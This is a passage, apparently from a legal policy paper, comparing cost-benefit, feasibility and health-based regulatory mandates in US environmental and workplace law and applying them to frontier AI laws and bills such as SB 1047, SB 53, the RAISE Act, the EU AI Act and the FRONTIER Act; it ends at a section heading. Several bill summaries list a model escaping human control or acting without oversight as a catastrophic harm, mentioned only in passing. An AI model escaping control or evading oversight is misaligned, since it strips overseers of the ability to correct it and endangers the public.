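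The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Michigan v. EPA* warned that lower courts might follow the majority's broad language and require agencies to consider cost unless Congress had clearly barred it. Courts have not done this with the air quality standards. In its June 2026 ruling on soot, the D.C. Circuit kept cost out of consideration, even though EPA itself now argued that ignoring it had been unreasonable.

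### After the end of deference

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The case arose because a federal agency had required owners of herring boats to pay for the observers on board. The statute authorized such charges for some other fisheries but did not mention them for herring. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a statute has a single best meaning and that judges must find it themselves.

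*Entergy* and *EME Homer* depend on deference, but *Whitman* does not, so it stands as before. In *Entergy*, Scalia called the Second Circuit's reading "certainly a plausible interpretation" and upheld EPA's reading only as a reasonable one. A court interpreting the same words for the first time today would have to choose the better reading. If it chose the Second Circuit's, EPA could not weigh costs against benefits under any president. But Roberts said that the earlier holdings remain binding, so the change matters mainly for provisions the Court has not yet interpreted and for new statutes, including any on AI.

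Roberts accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency discretion, and he mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that do so. One of his examples was the mercury provision from *Michigan*, under which a judge decides that EPA must consider cost to some extent, and EPA decides how, within reason. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, whether the agency wants to ignore cost or weigh it, so the drafters' choice between a word such as "appropriate" and a word such as "requisite" matters more than it used to.

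### Can a mandate be too vague?

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a company can argue that a mandate is so vague that the agency, in effect, makes the law. The Supreme Court asks whether Congress has supplied an "intelligible principle", and has found one missing only twice, both times in 1935.

Justice Rehnquist voted in both the benzene and the cotton dust cases to strike down the OSH Act's health provision, which would have made it the third provision the Court had struck down for delegating too much legislative power. He thought "to the extent feasible" left a basic policy choice to OSHA. According to the majority in *Whitman*, he would have upheld the provision if, like section 109 of the Clean Air Act, it had barred the agency from considering economic costs. For Rehnquist, then, a ban on considering cost made a mandate easier to defend as constitutional, because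 the agency did not have to trade one goal against another.

In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA had read section 109 without any principle for deciding "how much is too much" of a pollutant that has no safe level, and it invited EPA to adopt a narrower reading. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, rejected both the holding and the remedy. Scalia wrote that the Court had never demanded a precise stopping point and had upheld laws that told agencies to act in the "public interest" or to recover "excess profits". He also wrote that an agency could not cure an unlawful grant of power by using only part of it, because choosing which part to use would itself exercise that power. He added that Congress must give more guidance where an agency's power is wider. Congress could leave EPA to define "country elevators", a kind of grain store, but it had to give "substantial guidance"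 on air standards that affect the whole economy.

OSHA's safety standards are easier to challenge, because they rest only on the phrase "reasonably necessary or appropriate". In *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su* (2023), an Ohio contractor argued that the phrase gave the agency no guidance. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed 2–1. In July 2024 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, over the objections of Justices Thomas and Neil Gorsuch.

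The Court took up the doctrine a year later in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies to support service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. The challengers argued that the law set no limit on the amount. Kagan, writing for six justices, held that the word "sufficient" set one, because the agency must collect enough for the purposes Congress listed and may not collect more. Scalia had read "requisite" in a similar way. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito.

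A mandate that names a goal and some limit on pursuing it will therefore probably survive a direct constitutional challenge, but doubts about its constitutionality can still lead judges to read it narrowly. Courts are more likely to narrow a vague mandate than to strike it down. The benzene plurality adopted its significant-risk requirement partly because OSHA's power might otherwise have been unconstitutionally broad. Scalia refused to narrow section 109 in the same way, because a court can narrow a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only when the text allows more than one reading.

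### Analysis that the agency may not use

Presidents have added their own requirements. President Reagan's 1981 order required that a rule's benefits "outweigh" its costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with an order requiring that benefits "justify" costs, which leaves more room for effects that cannot be given a dollar value. Clinton's order also requires a full analysis of rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. President Obama reaffirmed the order in 2011.

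A company cannot sue an agency for breaking one of these orders. The orders also do not override a statute, so EPA must still ignore its own cost estimates when it sets an air quality standard. The companies in *Whitman* suspected that EPA secretly used those estimates. Scalia answered in a footnote that proof of this would be grounds for throwing out the standard, though not for changing the law. EPA had the opposite problem in the mercury case, where it had refused to base its finding on an analysis showing benefits of at least $37 billion a year. The analysis therefore could not be used to uphold the finding.

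President Trump extended the system with two orders in 2025. The first, issued in January, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's cost. It limits the cost of rules regardless of their benefits. The second, issued in February, subjected independent agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to White House review, from which earlier presidents had mostly exempted them.

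## What each kind of mandate has produced

Courts decide what a mandate allows, but its wording does not guarantee how an agency will behave. Agencies' records are hard to compare because Congress chose different mandates for different kinds of hazards. It chose cost-benefit mandates for pesticides and industrial chemicals, which are useful products, and a health-based mandate for common air pollutants, which are unwanted. If one program spends more per life saved than another, the reason may be the hazard, the agency's budget, the politics of the period or a lawsuit rather than the mandate. The most informative studies therefore follow one program before and after a change, or compare the limit an agency chose with others it considered for the same pollutant.

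### What EPA would pay to prevent a cancer

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, studied three sets of EPA decisions about cancer-causing substances. For the first two, EPA decided under cost-benefit mandates whether to ban 39 asbestos products and whether to ban 19 pesticide ingredients across 245 uses on food crops. For the third, it regulated four toxic air pollutants from 40 kinds of source under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which was health-based until 1990.

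For most of the asbestos products, EPA had estimated how many cancers a ban would prevent, *M*, and what it would cost, *C*. Van Houtven and Cropper assumed that EPA tended to ban a product when *aM* + *bC* was positive, with *b* negative because cost counts against a ban. They found the values of *a* and *b* that best fit EPA's decisions. The ratio −*a*/*b* is the most EPA would have society pay to prevent one cancer. With *a* at 4.85 and *b* at −0.099, it comes to about $49 million in 1989 dollars.

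This figure is a cutoff, so the average cost per cancer prevented was much lower. EPA banned asbestos in replacement drum brakes, where preventing a case of cancer cost about $100,000, but declined to ban asbestos diaphragms, where it cost $10.8 billion.

| Decisions | Mandate | Cutoff per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | Cost-benefit | $49M |
| Pesticides, for workers who apply them | Cost-benefit | $52M |
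| Air toxics, 1975–1987 | Health-based | $15–16M |
| Air toxics, 1987–1990 | Health-based, after a court ruling | $194–217M |

EPA was not supposed to consider cost when it set limits for air toxics, but cost helps explain its choices before 1987. That year, in a case about vinyl chloride, the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA had improperly considered cost and could consider it only after bringing the risk down to an acceptable level. After that, EPA appears to have ignored cost wherever the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was above 1 in 10,000. Below that risk, it kept its old cutoff of about $15 million.

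Two EPA decisions illustrate the new pattern. In 1990, the agency required controls on benzene waste that cost $98 million a year and prevented about one cancer every two years, or $179 million per cancer prevented. Before the controls, the most exposed neighbor faced a cancer risk of 1 in 500. In 1989, EPA left surface uranium mines alone, where the highest risk was about 1 in 21,000, although controls would have cost only $36 million per cancer prevented.

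The difference between the asbestos and early air toxics cutoffs is weak evidence about the effects of mandates, because the hazards affected different people. Asbestos and pesticides mainly endangered workers, and EPA seems to have given workers' cancers more weight. In the pesticide decisions, it implicitly valued preventing a consumer's cancer at less than $100,000, possibly because officials distrusted the high estimates of how much pesticide stays on food.

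The change in 1987 is stronger evidence, since the agency, the statute and the type of pollutant all stayed the same. Van Houtven and Cropper also tested whether EPA had begun to change before the ruling and found no sign that it had. Their estimate of the later cutoff is rough because they had few decisions to work with. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that a ban on considering cost had little effect until a court enforced it, and a large effect afterward.

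The cost-benefit mandates did not keep costs close to what people seem willing to pay for safety, either. Wage studies at the time suggested that workers in risky jobs received about $5 million in extra pay per death, a tenth of EPA's cutoff for asbestos. Congress had told EPA to weigh costs against benefits but had not said how much weight to give each.

EPA was also less likely to ban a pesticide use when it had no estimate of the cancer risk to consumers. One would expect this where the agency bears the burden of proof.

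### How ignoring cost can produce weaker limits

Livermore and Revesz found that EPA's health-based air quality standards were often weaker than a cost-benefit test would support, even though a health-based mandate sounds stricter. Using EPA's own economic analyses of the standards, they concluded that a cost-benefit test would have led to a stricter limit for all five pollutants they examined.

Their evidence on lead shows how much the conclusion depends on the discount rate. The table gives the yearly net benefits of three limits EPA considered in 2008, using the midpoints of its cost and benefit ranges. The limits are in micrograms per cubic meter of air.

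| Limit | Discounting at 3 percent | Discounting at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2,660M | $539M |
| 0.15 (adopted) | $3,825M | −$60M |
| 0.10 | $4,855M | −$205M |

The strictest limit has the largest net benefit at a 3 percent discount rate, while the loosest does at 7 percent. Livermore and Revesz averaged across the two rates, which favors 0.10, but someone who prefers the higher rate would conclude that EPA had been too strict.

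Their case on ozone has a similar weakness. In 2015, EPA chose a limit of 70 parts per billion rather than 65. Outside California, the stricter limit would have added about $3.5 billion a year in net benefits at the middle of EPA's range, but at the low end its costs would have exceeded its benefits by $1 billion. EPA's analysis of its previous ozone standard, set in 2008, had even suggested that that standard was too strict. The evidence therefore supports the claim that health-based limits are often weaker than cost-benefit analysis would justify, but not that they always are.

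Livermore and Revesz offer two explanations. One is that EPA's scientific review for a health-based limit covers only the harm done by the pollutant being limited, while a cost-benefit analysis also counts the benefits of reducing other pollutants that the same controls remove. For example, cuts in fine particles accounted for about two-thirds of the health benefits EPA expected from the 2015 ozone standard.

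The second explanation is that officials still worry about cost when the law tells them to ignore it. They may choose a moderate limit because a stricter one sounds expensive, without being able to ask whether the extra protection is worth the price. This is harder to prove, because an agency has good legal reasons not to admit it. EPA's reluctance to set a much stricter lead limit in 1978 is consistent with this explanation.

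This study compares different limits for the same pollutant, so its results are not skewed by Congress's choice of different mandates for different hazards. But it requires dollar values for health effects, which EPA no longer calculates for fine particles and ozone.

### Rules issued and years taken

The clearest change in output followed Congress's switch to technology-based limits on toxic air pollutants in 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* reports that EPA had regulated only seven of these pollutants in the previous 20 years. After the switch, EPA named 174 categories of industry to regulate, and by May 2002 it had issued final standards for 118 of them.

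One pollutant can come from several industries, but the old program was small whether measured by pollutants or industries. For four of its seven pollutants, EPA had considered about 40 kinds of sources and left many of them unregulated.

But Congress changed more than the mandate. It listed 189 pollutants in the statute, as EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* explains, so EPA no longer had to make a trigger finding for each one. It also set deadlines, and if EPA fell 18 months behind, the work of developing limits would pass to states and industries. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the changes as a whole. The technology-based mandate probably helped, since EPA no longer had to find a safe level first. EPA still missed the November 2000 deadline for finishing the standards, and the 56 categories without them in 2002 included 84,000 large emitters.

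Research on OSHA suggests that deadlines by themselves can make rulemaking much faster. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 major standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, averaging seven years and nine months. The nine with timetables set by Congress or a court averaged four years and seven months. Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, such as public comment, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

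The feasibility mandate creates a lot of work for OSHA, which has to study each industry. Its staff rely on worksite visits that employers can refuse, and designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. But the mandate cannot explain most of the delay in issuing standards. OSHA took about 70 percent longer to issue them in the 1990s than in the 1980s under the same statute. Safety standards, which the feasibility clause does not cover, took two years longer on average than health standards, although this is partly because more of the health standards had deadlines.

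Officials and outside experts told GAO that the main causes of delay in OSHA's standards were procedures added since 1980, changing priorities and the demanding standard of judicial review. OSHA's fastest standard, a 1989 update of its exposure limits, took only 15 months, but a court later struck down the whole standard.

Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) adds that OSHA took about 50 percent longer than EPA to adopt rules, and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation. These comparisons are weaker evidence about mandates because the agencies regulate different things under different procedures. For example, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality standards regularly, while the OSH Act has no such requirement.

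Two laws with cost-benefit mandates have produced different results. After EPA lost the asbestos case, it did not ban any other existing chemical under the original Toxic Substances Control Act. Under the pesticide law, it banned 96 of the 245 pesticide uses that Van Houtven and Cropper studied. That law requires a product to be registered, and EPA can cancel the registration. EPA did not have to show, as it did for asbestos, that it had chosen the "least burdensome" remedy. The contrast suggests that procedure and the burden of proof can matter as much as the instruction to weigh costs.

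### League tables of cost per life saved

Critics of regulation often cite tables that rank safety measures by their cost per life saved. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures that reduce fatal injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

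In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

The law professor Heinzerling (2002) objected in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that nobody was spending much of this money. EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the original study were controls on toxic substances, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, would have cost $99 billion per year of life saved, and EPA had never proposed it.

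Tengs replied that, according to experts her team had interviewed, some companies might have adopted such controls without a rule. Heinzerling thought this unlikely, since companies rarely spend millions of dollars on pollution controls that the law does not require. Her objection badly weakens the estimate of 60,200 lives. It weakens the medians less, because a control can be expensive whether or not anyone installs it. But the medians then describe the options that analysts happened to study rather than the rules agencies issued.

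An older table by John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, shows how much estimates of a rule's cost per life saved depend on the method. Heinzerling explains in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* that Morrall discounted future lives at 10 percent a year. He estimated that an OSHA rule on arsenic would save 11.7 lives a year, but discounting cut this to about 0.35. He also replaced some agencies' risk estimates with lower ones. Without these adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules he assessed would have cost less than $5 million per life. Heinzerling accepts that neither set of numbers is simply correct, because the choice between them depends partly on how much a life saved decades from now should count today.

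Such tables are also poor evidence about which mandate works best, because they group measures by hazard, and agencies controlled toxic substances under every kind of mandate. At least 31 of the environmental measures in the follow-up study were bans on asbestos products, which EPA had considered under a cost-benefit mandate, so their high cost is not evidence against health-based or technology-based rules.

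### Predicted and actual costs

Feasibility and cost-benefit mandates both require an agency to predict what a rule will cost. Companies met the cotton dust and vinyl chloride standards for much less than forecast, but these two famous cases may not be typical. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules. Total cost was overestimated for 14 of them and underestimated for three.

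Errors in the estimated cost of each unit of pollution or exposure removed were less one-sided. An earlier draft covering 25 rules, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), breaks these results down by agency. EPA's unit cost estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. OSHA's were too high for three, too low for two and about right for three.

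Forecasts of total cost were worse mainly because agencies misjudged how much a rule would accomplish. OSHA overestimated the reduction in harm or exposure in five of eight cases. Some companies did not comply, and others had less to clean up than the agency thought. Doing less lowers companies' costs but also gives the public less protection.

New technology explains much of the remaining error, especially for rules that let companies trade permits or pay a fee. Forecasts were too high for seven of the eight such rules. For example, analysts expected equipment at coal plants to remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas, but it typically removed about 95 percent.

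Harrington and colleagues compared each rule's forecast with its own outcome, so differences between hazards do not undermine their findings. Their sample is more of a concern, because they could include only rules that someone had gone back to study, and agencies have little reason to check their own forecasts. They also did not sort the rules by mandate, so their results cannot show whether one kind of mandate leads to better predictions.

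The reason a cost estimate was too high affects what the agency should have done differently. Suppose OSHA expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 a year each, or $20 million in total, for protection it values at $30 million. If only half the plants comply, the cost falls to $10 million and the benefit to $15 million. The rule still passes a cost-benefit test, and the controls are just as affordable for each plant that installs them. If instead every plant complies for $100,000, the cost also falls to $10 million, but the benefit stays at $30 million. OSHA may then have rejected a stricter limit that was both affordable and worth its cost.

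## What current frontier AI laws and bills require

American state laws on frontier models make companies disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but let them decide how much to accept. Two earlier state bills would have prohibited "unreasonable risk". The FRONTIER Act would create a national cost-benefit test. European rules rely mainly on the word "acceptable".

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Level of risk | Who judges it first |
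|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Amended before taking effect | No "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Developer |
| California SB 53, final RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | None | No one |
| FRONTIER Act, regular assessments | Pending in the House | Benefits "outweigh" catastrophic risk | Licensed verifier |
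| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Pending in the House | No "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted | "Acceptable" residual risk, reduced as far as "technically feasible" | Provider |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Voluntary | The developer's own acceptance criteria, with a safety margin | Developer |

### "Unreasonable risk" in California and New York

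In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer judged it wrongly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them.

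New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill flatly banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final law still requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it drops the ban.

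Unlike the old section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, neither bill listed the factors that make a risk unreasonable. A developer would have had to guess whether a court would consider the model's benefits, the cost of further safeguards, or only the danger.

### Disclosure without a limit

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, was the model for the final New York law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so one whose framework tolerated a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe could still comply, though its customers and legislators could see the figure and object. Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.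 The Illinois bill provides for outside audits but, like SB 53, sets no acceptable level of risk.

These laws impose duties on developers above a certain size. But unlike the statutes behind air and workplace standards, they set no target for how much risk to allow. A regulator can penalize a company for breaking its promises, but not because those promises were too weak.

### "Acceptable" risk in Europe

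The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and must judge the residual risk to be "acceptable". The feasibility wording resembles the OSH Act's, but the word "technically" seems to rule out considering whether the provider can afford the change. The Act does not specify how much residual risk is acceptable, or whether a system's benefits can justify a larger risk.

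The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, again without setting an acceptable level of risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to set acceptance criteria for each risk, based mainly on measurable tiers of model capability. They must then add a safety margin to cover weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

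Suppose a company decides that a model may score at most 50 percent on a test of weapons knowledge, but believes its testers could be underestimating the model's ability by 10 points. It would then treat 40 percent as the limit. EPA reasons similarly when it sets an air standard, except that here the company chooses both the limit and the margin for error.

### The FRONTIER Act's test and who applies it

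Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked on the draft with him, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk". Whoever applies the definition must consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk.

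This is the test that requires only that benefits exceed costs, and the cost it counts is the danger from the model. It does not require every safeguard that would be worth its price, so a very useful model could pass without a cheap precaution. Any anticipated benefit counts, but a harm counts only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of a listed kind would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The listed kinds are help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. Thousands of small frauds enabled by a model would not count.

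The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50M | At least $1B | Publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year |
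| Very large | Over $5B | At least $10B | Hire a licensed verifier |

Developers do not have to apply the benefits test themselves. A large developer picks the thresholds for its own framework, as under SB 53. An auditor checks each year whether the developer followed it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

Independent verification organizations, private bodies that the Under Secretary would license, would apply the test. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls the definition the "benchmark" for their assessments. At least every six months, a verifier must report whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve the acceptable level, and recommend fixes if they don't. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about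 the recommendations, and the verifier then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must report that within seven days. These requirements also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The Under Secretary also applies the test when granting and revoking licenses. To grant one, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could measure the same model's benefits differently and both hold licenses. The Under Secretary must revoke a license if models the verifier approved fail the test, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

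The main gap is in the penalties. A very large developer can owe up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, ignoring a deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but not for missing the acceptable level or rejecting a verifier's advice. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must address circumstances "mandating corrective action", so an ambitious official might make some fixes compulsory, but the bill sets no specific penalty for refusing them. The developer must publish the verifier's report, with redactions, within 30 days. A finding that a model's risks outweighed its benefits would embarrass the developer, but the model could stay on the market unless the danger was imminent.

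### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the bill separately lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, but only after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The section does not mention cost or benefit. The Secretary does not have to show that the model fails the benefits test or identify a fix before issuing an order.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, and it lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the risk is too urgent. At a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The Secretary must lift the order once the model no longer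 presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violators face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators face up to 10 years in prison.

The two instructions can point in different directions, as the next table shows for a very large developer.

| | Danger is not imminent | Danger is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risk | No action | The Secretary may suspend the model |
| Risk outweighs benefits | The verifier reports the failure and recommends fixes | The verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model |

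Under the FRONTIER Act, a highly beneficial model can pass its regular assessment and still be suspended. This resembles the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, under which EPA determines whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost. But that statute requires EPA to remove an unreasonable risk once it has found one, while the FRONTIER Act only permits the Secretary to act.

### A changed Congress and rival proposals

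The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). If it does not become law before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

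Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The reported changes do not include a new definition of acceptable mitigation.

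The July text makes a large change on state laws. It bars states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A state ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk does not clearly fall into any of these areas, so the July text might override the disclosure laws but leave room for a new version of SB 1047. A developer could still argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal test.

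On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and let states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs describes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement does not specify how much risk a model may pose outside such emergencies. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

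Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a model only by asking a federal judge. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. Bullock adds that limiting those powers makes some sense if one fears that a president would use them against a disfavored company.

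On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. It includes mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency before deployment. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to test them for cyber and weapons capabilities. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Deployment would therefore be the default when evidence was lacking, much as untested chemicals stayed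 on the market under the old Toxic Substances Control Act.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to Congress setting the limit itself, as it did with PCBs. The bill would pause development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. A system's benefits would not exempt it from that ban.

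Any of these bills would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

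### How American judges would read the phrases

Under *Loper Bright*, federal judges would decide for themselves what the FRONTIER Act's words mean. The Act's word "outweigh" plainly requires a comparison, so a verifier who considered only risk would misapply the definition. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court had to infer a similar duty from the word "appropriate".

The definition is less clear about whether the cost of safeguards counts. It mentions only benefits and catastrophic risks, and a judge who followed *Whitman* would hesitate to add another factor, so the developer's expense of installing a safeguard probably would not count. But if the safeguard made a model slower, or made it refuse useful requests, the comparison would include that loss because it reduces the model's benefits.

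The FRONTIER Act's definition makes benefits part of what counts as "acceptable", which rules out the reading the D.C. Circuit adopted in the 1987 vinyl chloride case. The court made EPA bring risk down to an acceptable level before it considered cost. A judge could read an undefined "acceptable", like the one in the EU's AI Act, in the same way.

Judges would probably leave most of the weighing to the Under Secretary, because deciding whether a verifier's plan is "adequate" takes judgment, much like applying the word "appropriate". The question might seldom reach a court. A verifier is a private body and its opinion triggers no penalty, so a developer who disagreed with it would have little to appeal. The most likely plaintiff is a verifier that has lost its license.

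A developer might instead argue that Congress cannot hand such a judgment to private bodies. The Supreme Court's 2025 telephone subsidy case suggests that this argument would fail. The Court let a private company help run the subsidy program because the federal agency still made the final decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers likewise advise and report, but only the government can stop a model.

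"Imminent catastrophic risk" is harder to interpret, but a judge would probably require the harm itself to be imminent. The bill defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Read literally, this definition covers a model that has a material chance of contributing to 51 deaths in ten years' time, because the risk exists now. But the bill requires a verifier to alert the Secretary only when a model falls short "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", and those words would add almost nothing if every existing catastrophic risk were imminent.

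The bill does not specify how probable a "material" risk must be. The benzene plurality's one-in-a-thousand example concerned one worker's death, while the bill's threshold for casualties is 51 deaths or serious injuries. *Ethyl* would support accepting a lower probability for a greater harm, and the benefits test's reference to probability and magnitude suggests that Congress took the same view.

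Section 8 does not mention cost, and that silence could be read in two ways. Congress would have mentioned benefits elsewhere in the Act but not here, which under *Whitman* suggests that the Secretary may not count them when deciding whether a danger exists. But the Secretary "may" issue an order and can restrict some uses of a model and allow others, so the silence could, as in *Entergy*, leave room to consider benefits when choosing the remedy. If hospitals relied on a model that could also help attackers write malicious code, the Secretary could cut off public access and let the hospitals keep using it. A court could set aside an order it found arbitrary, but apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had followed.

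An American court would probably read "technically feasible" as a stricter standard than the OSH Act's "feasible". The word "technically" would give a judge a reason to drop the economic half of OSHA's test, which requires that the industry be able to survive the expense.

State judges would have interpreted "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and *Loper Bright* does not bind them when they interpret their own state's laws. In negligence cases, they usually compare a risk with the usefulness of the conduct and the burden of avoiding it. That approach would have let a developer defend a dangerous model by pointing to its benefits. A judge could instead have ignored cost, as EPA must when it judges a chemical's risk. But the negligence reading was more likely, because Congress had to write that exclusion into the chemical statute and neither state bill contained one.

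## A health-based limit for frontier AI

If Congress told an agency to protect public safety from frontier models in the words the Clean Air Act uses for public health, the agency could not consider how useful a model is or what its safeguards cost. It could set a numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe, or ban a kind of system until someone shows it is safe.

### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

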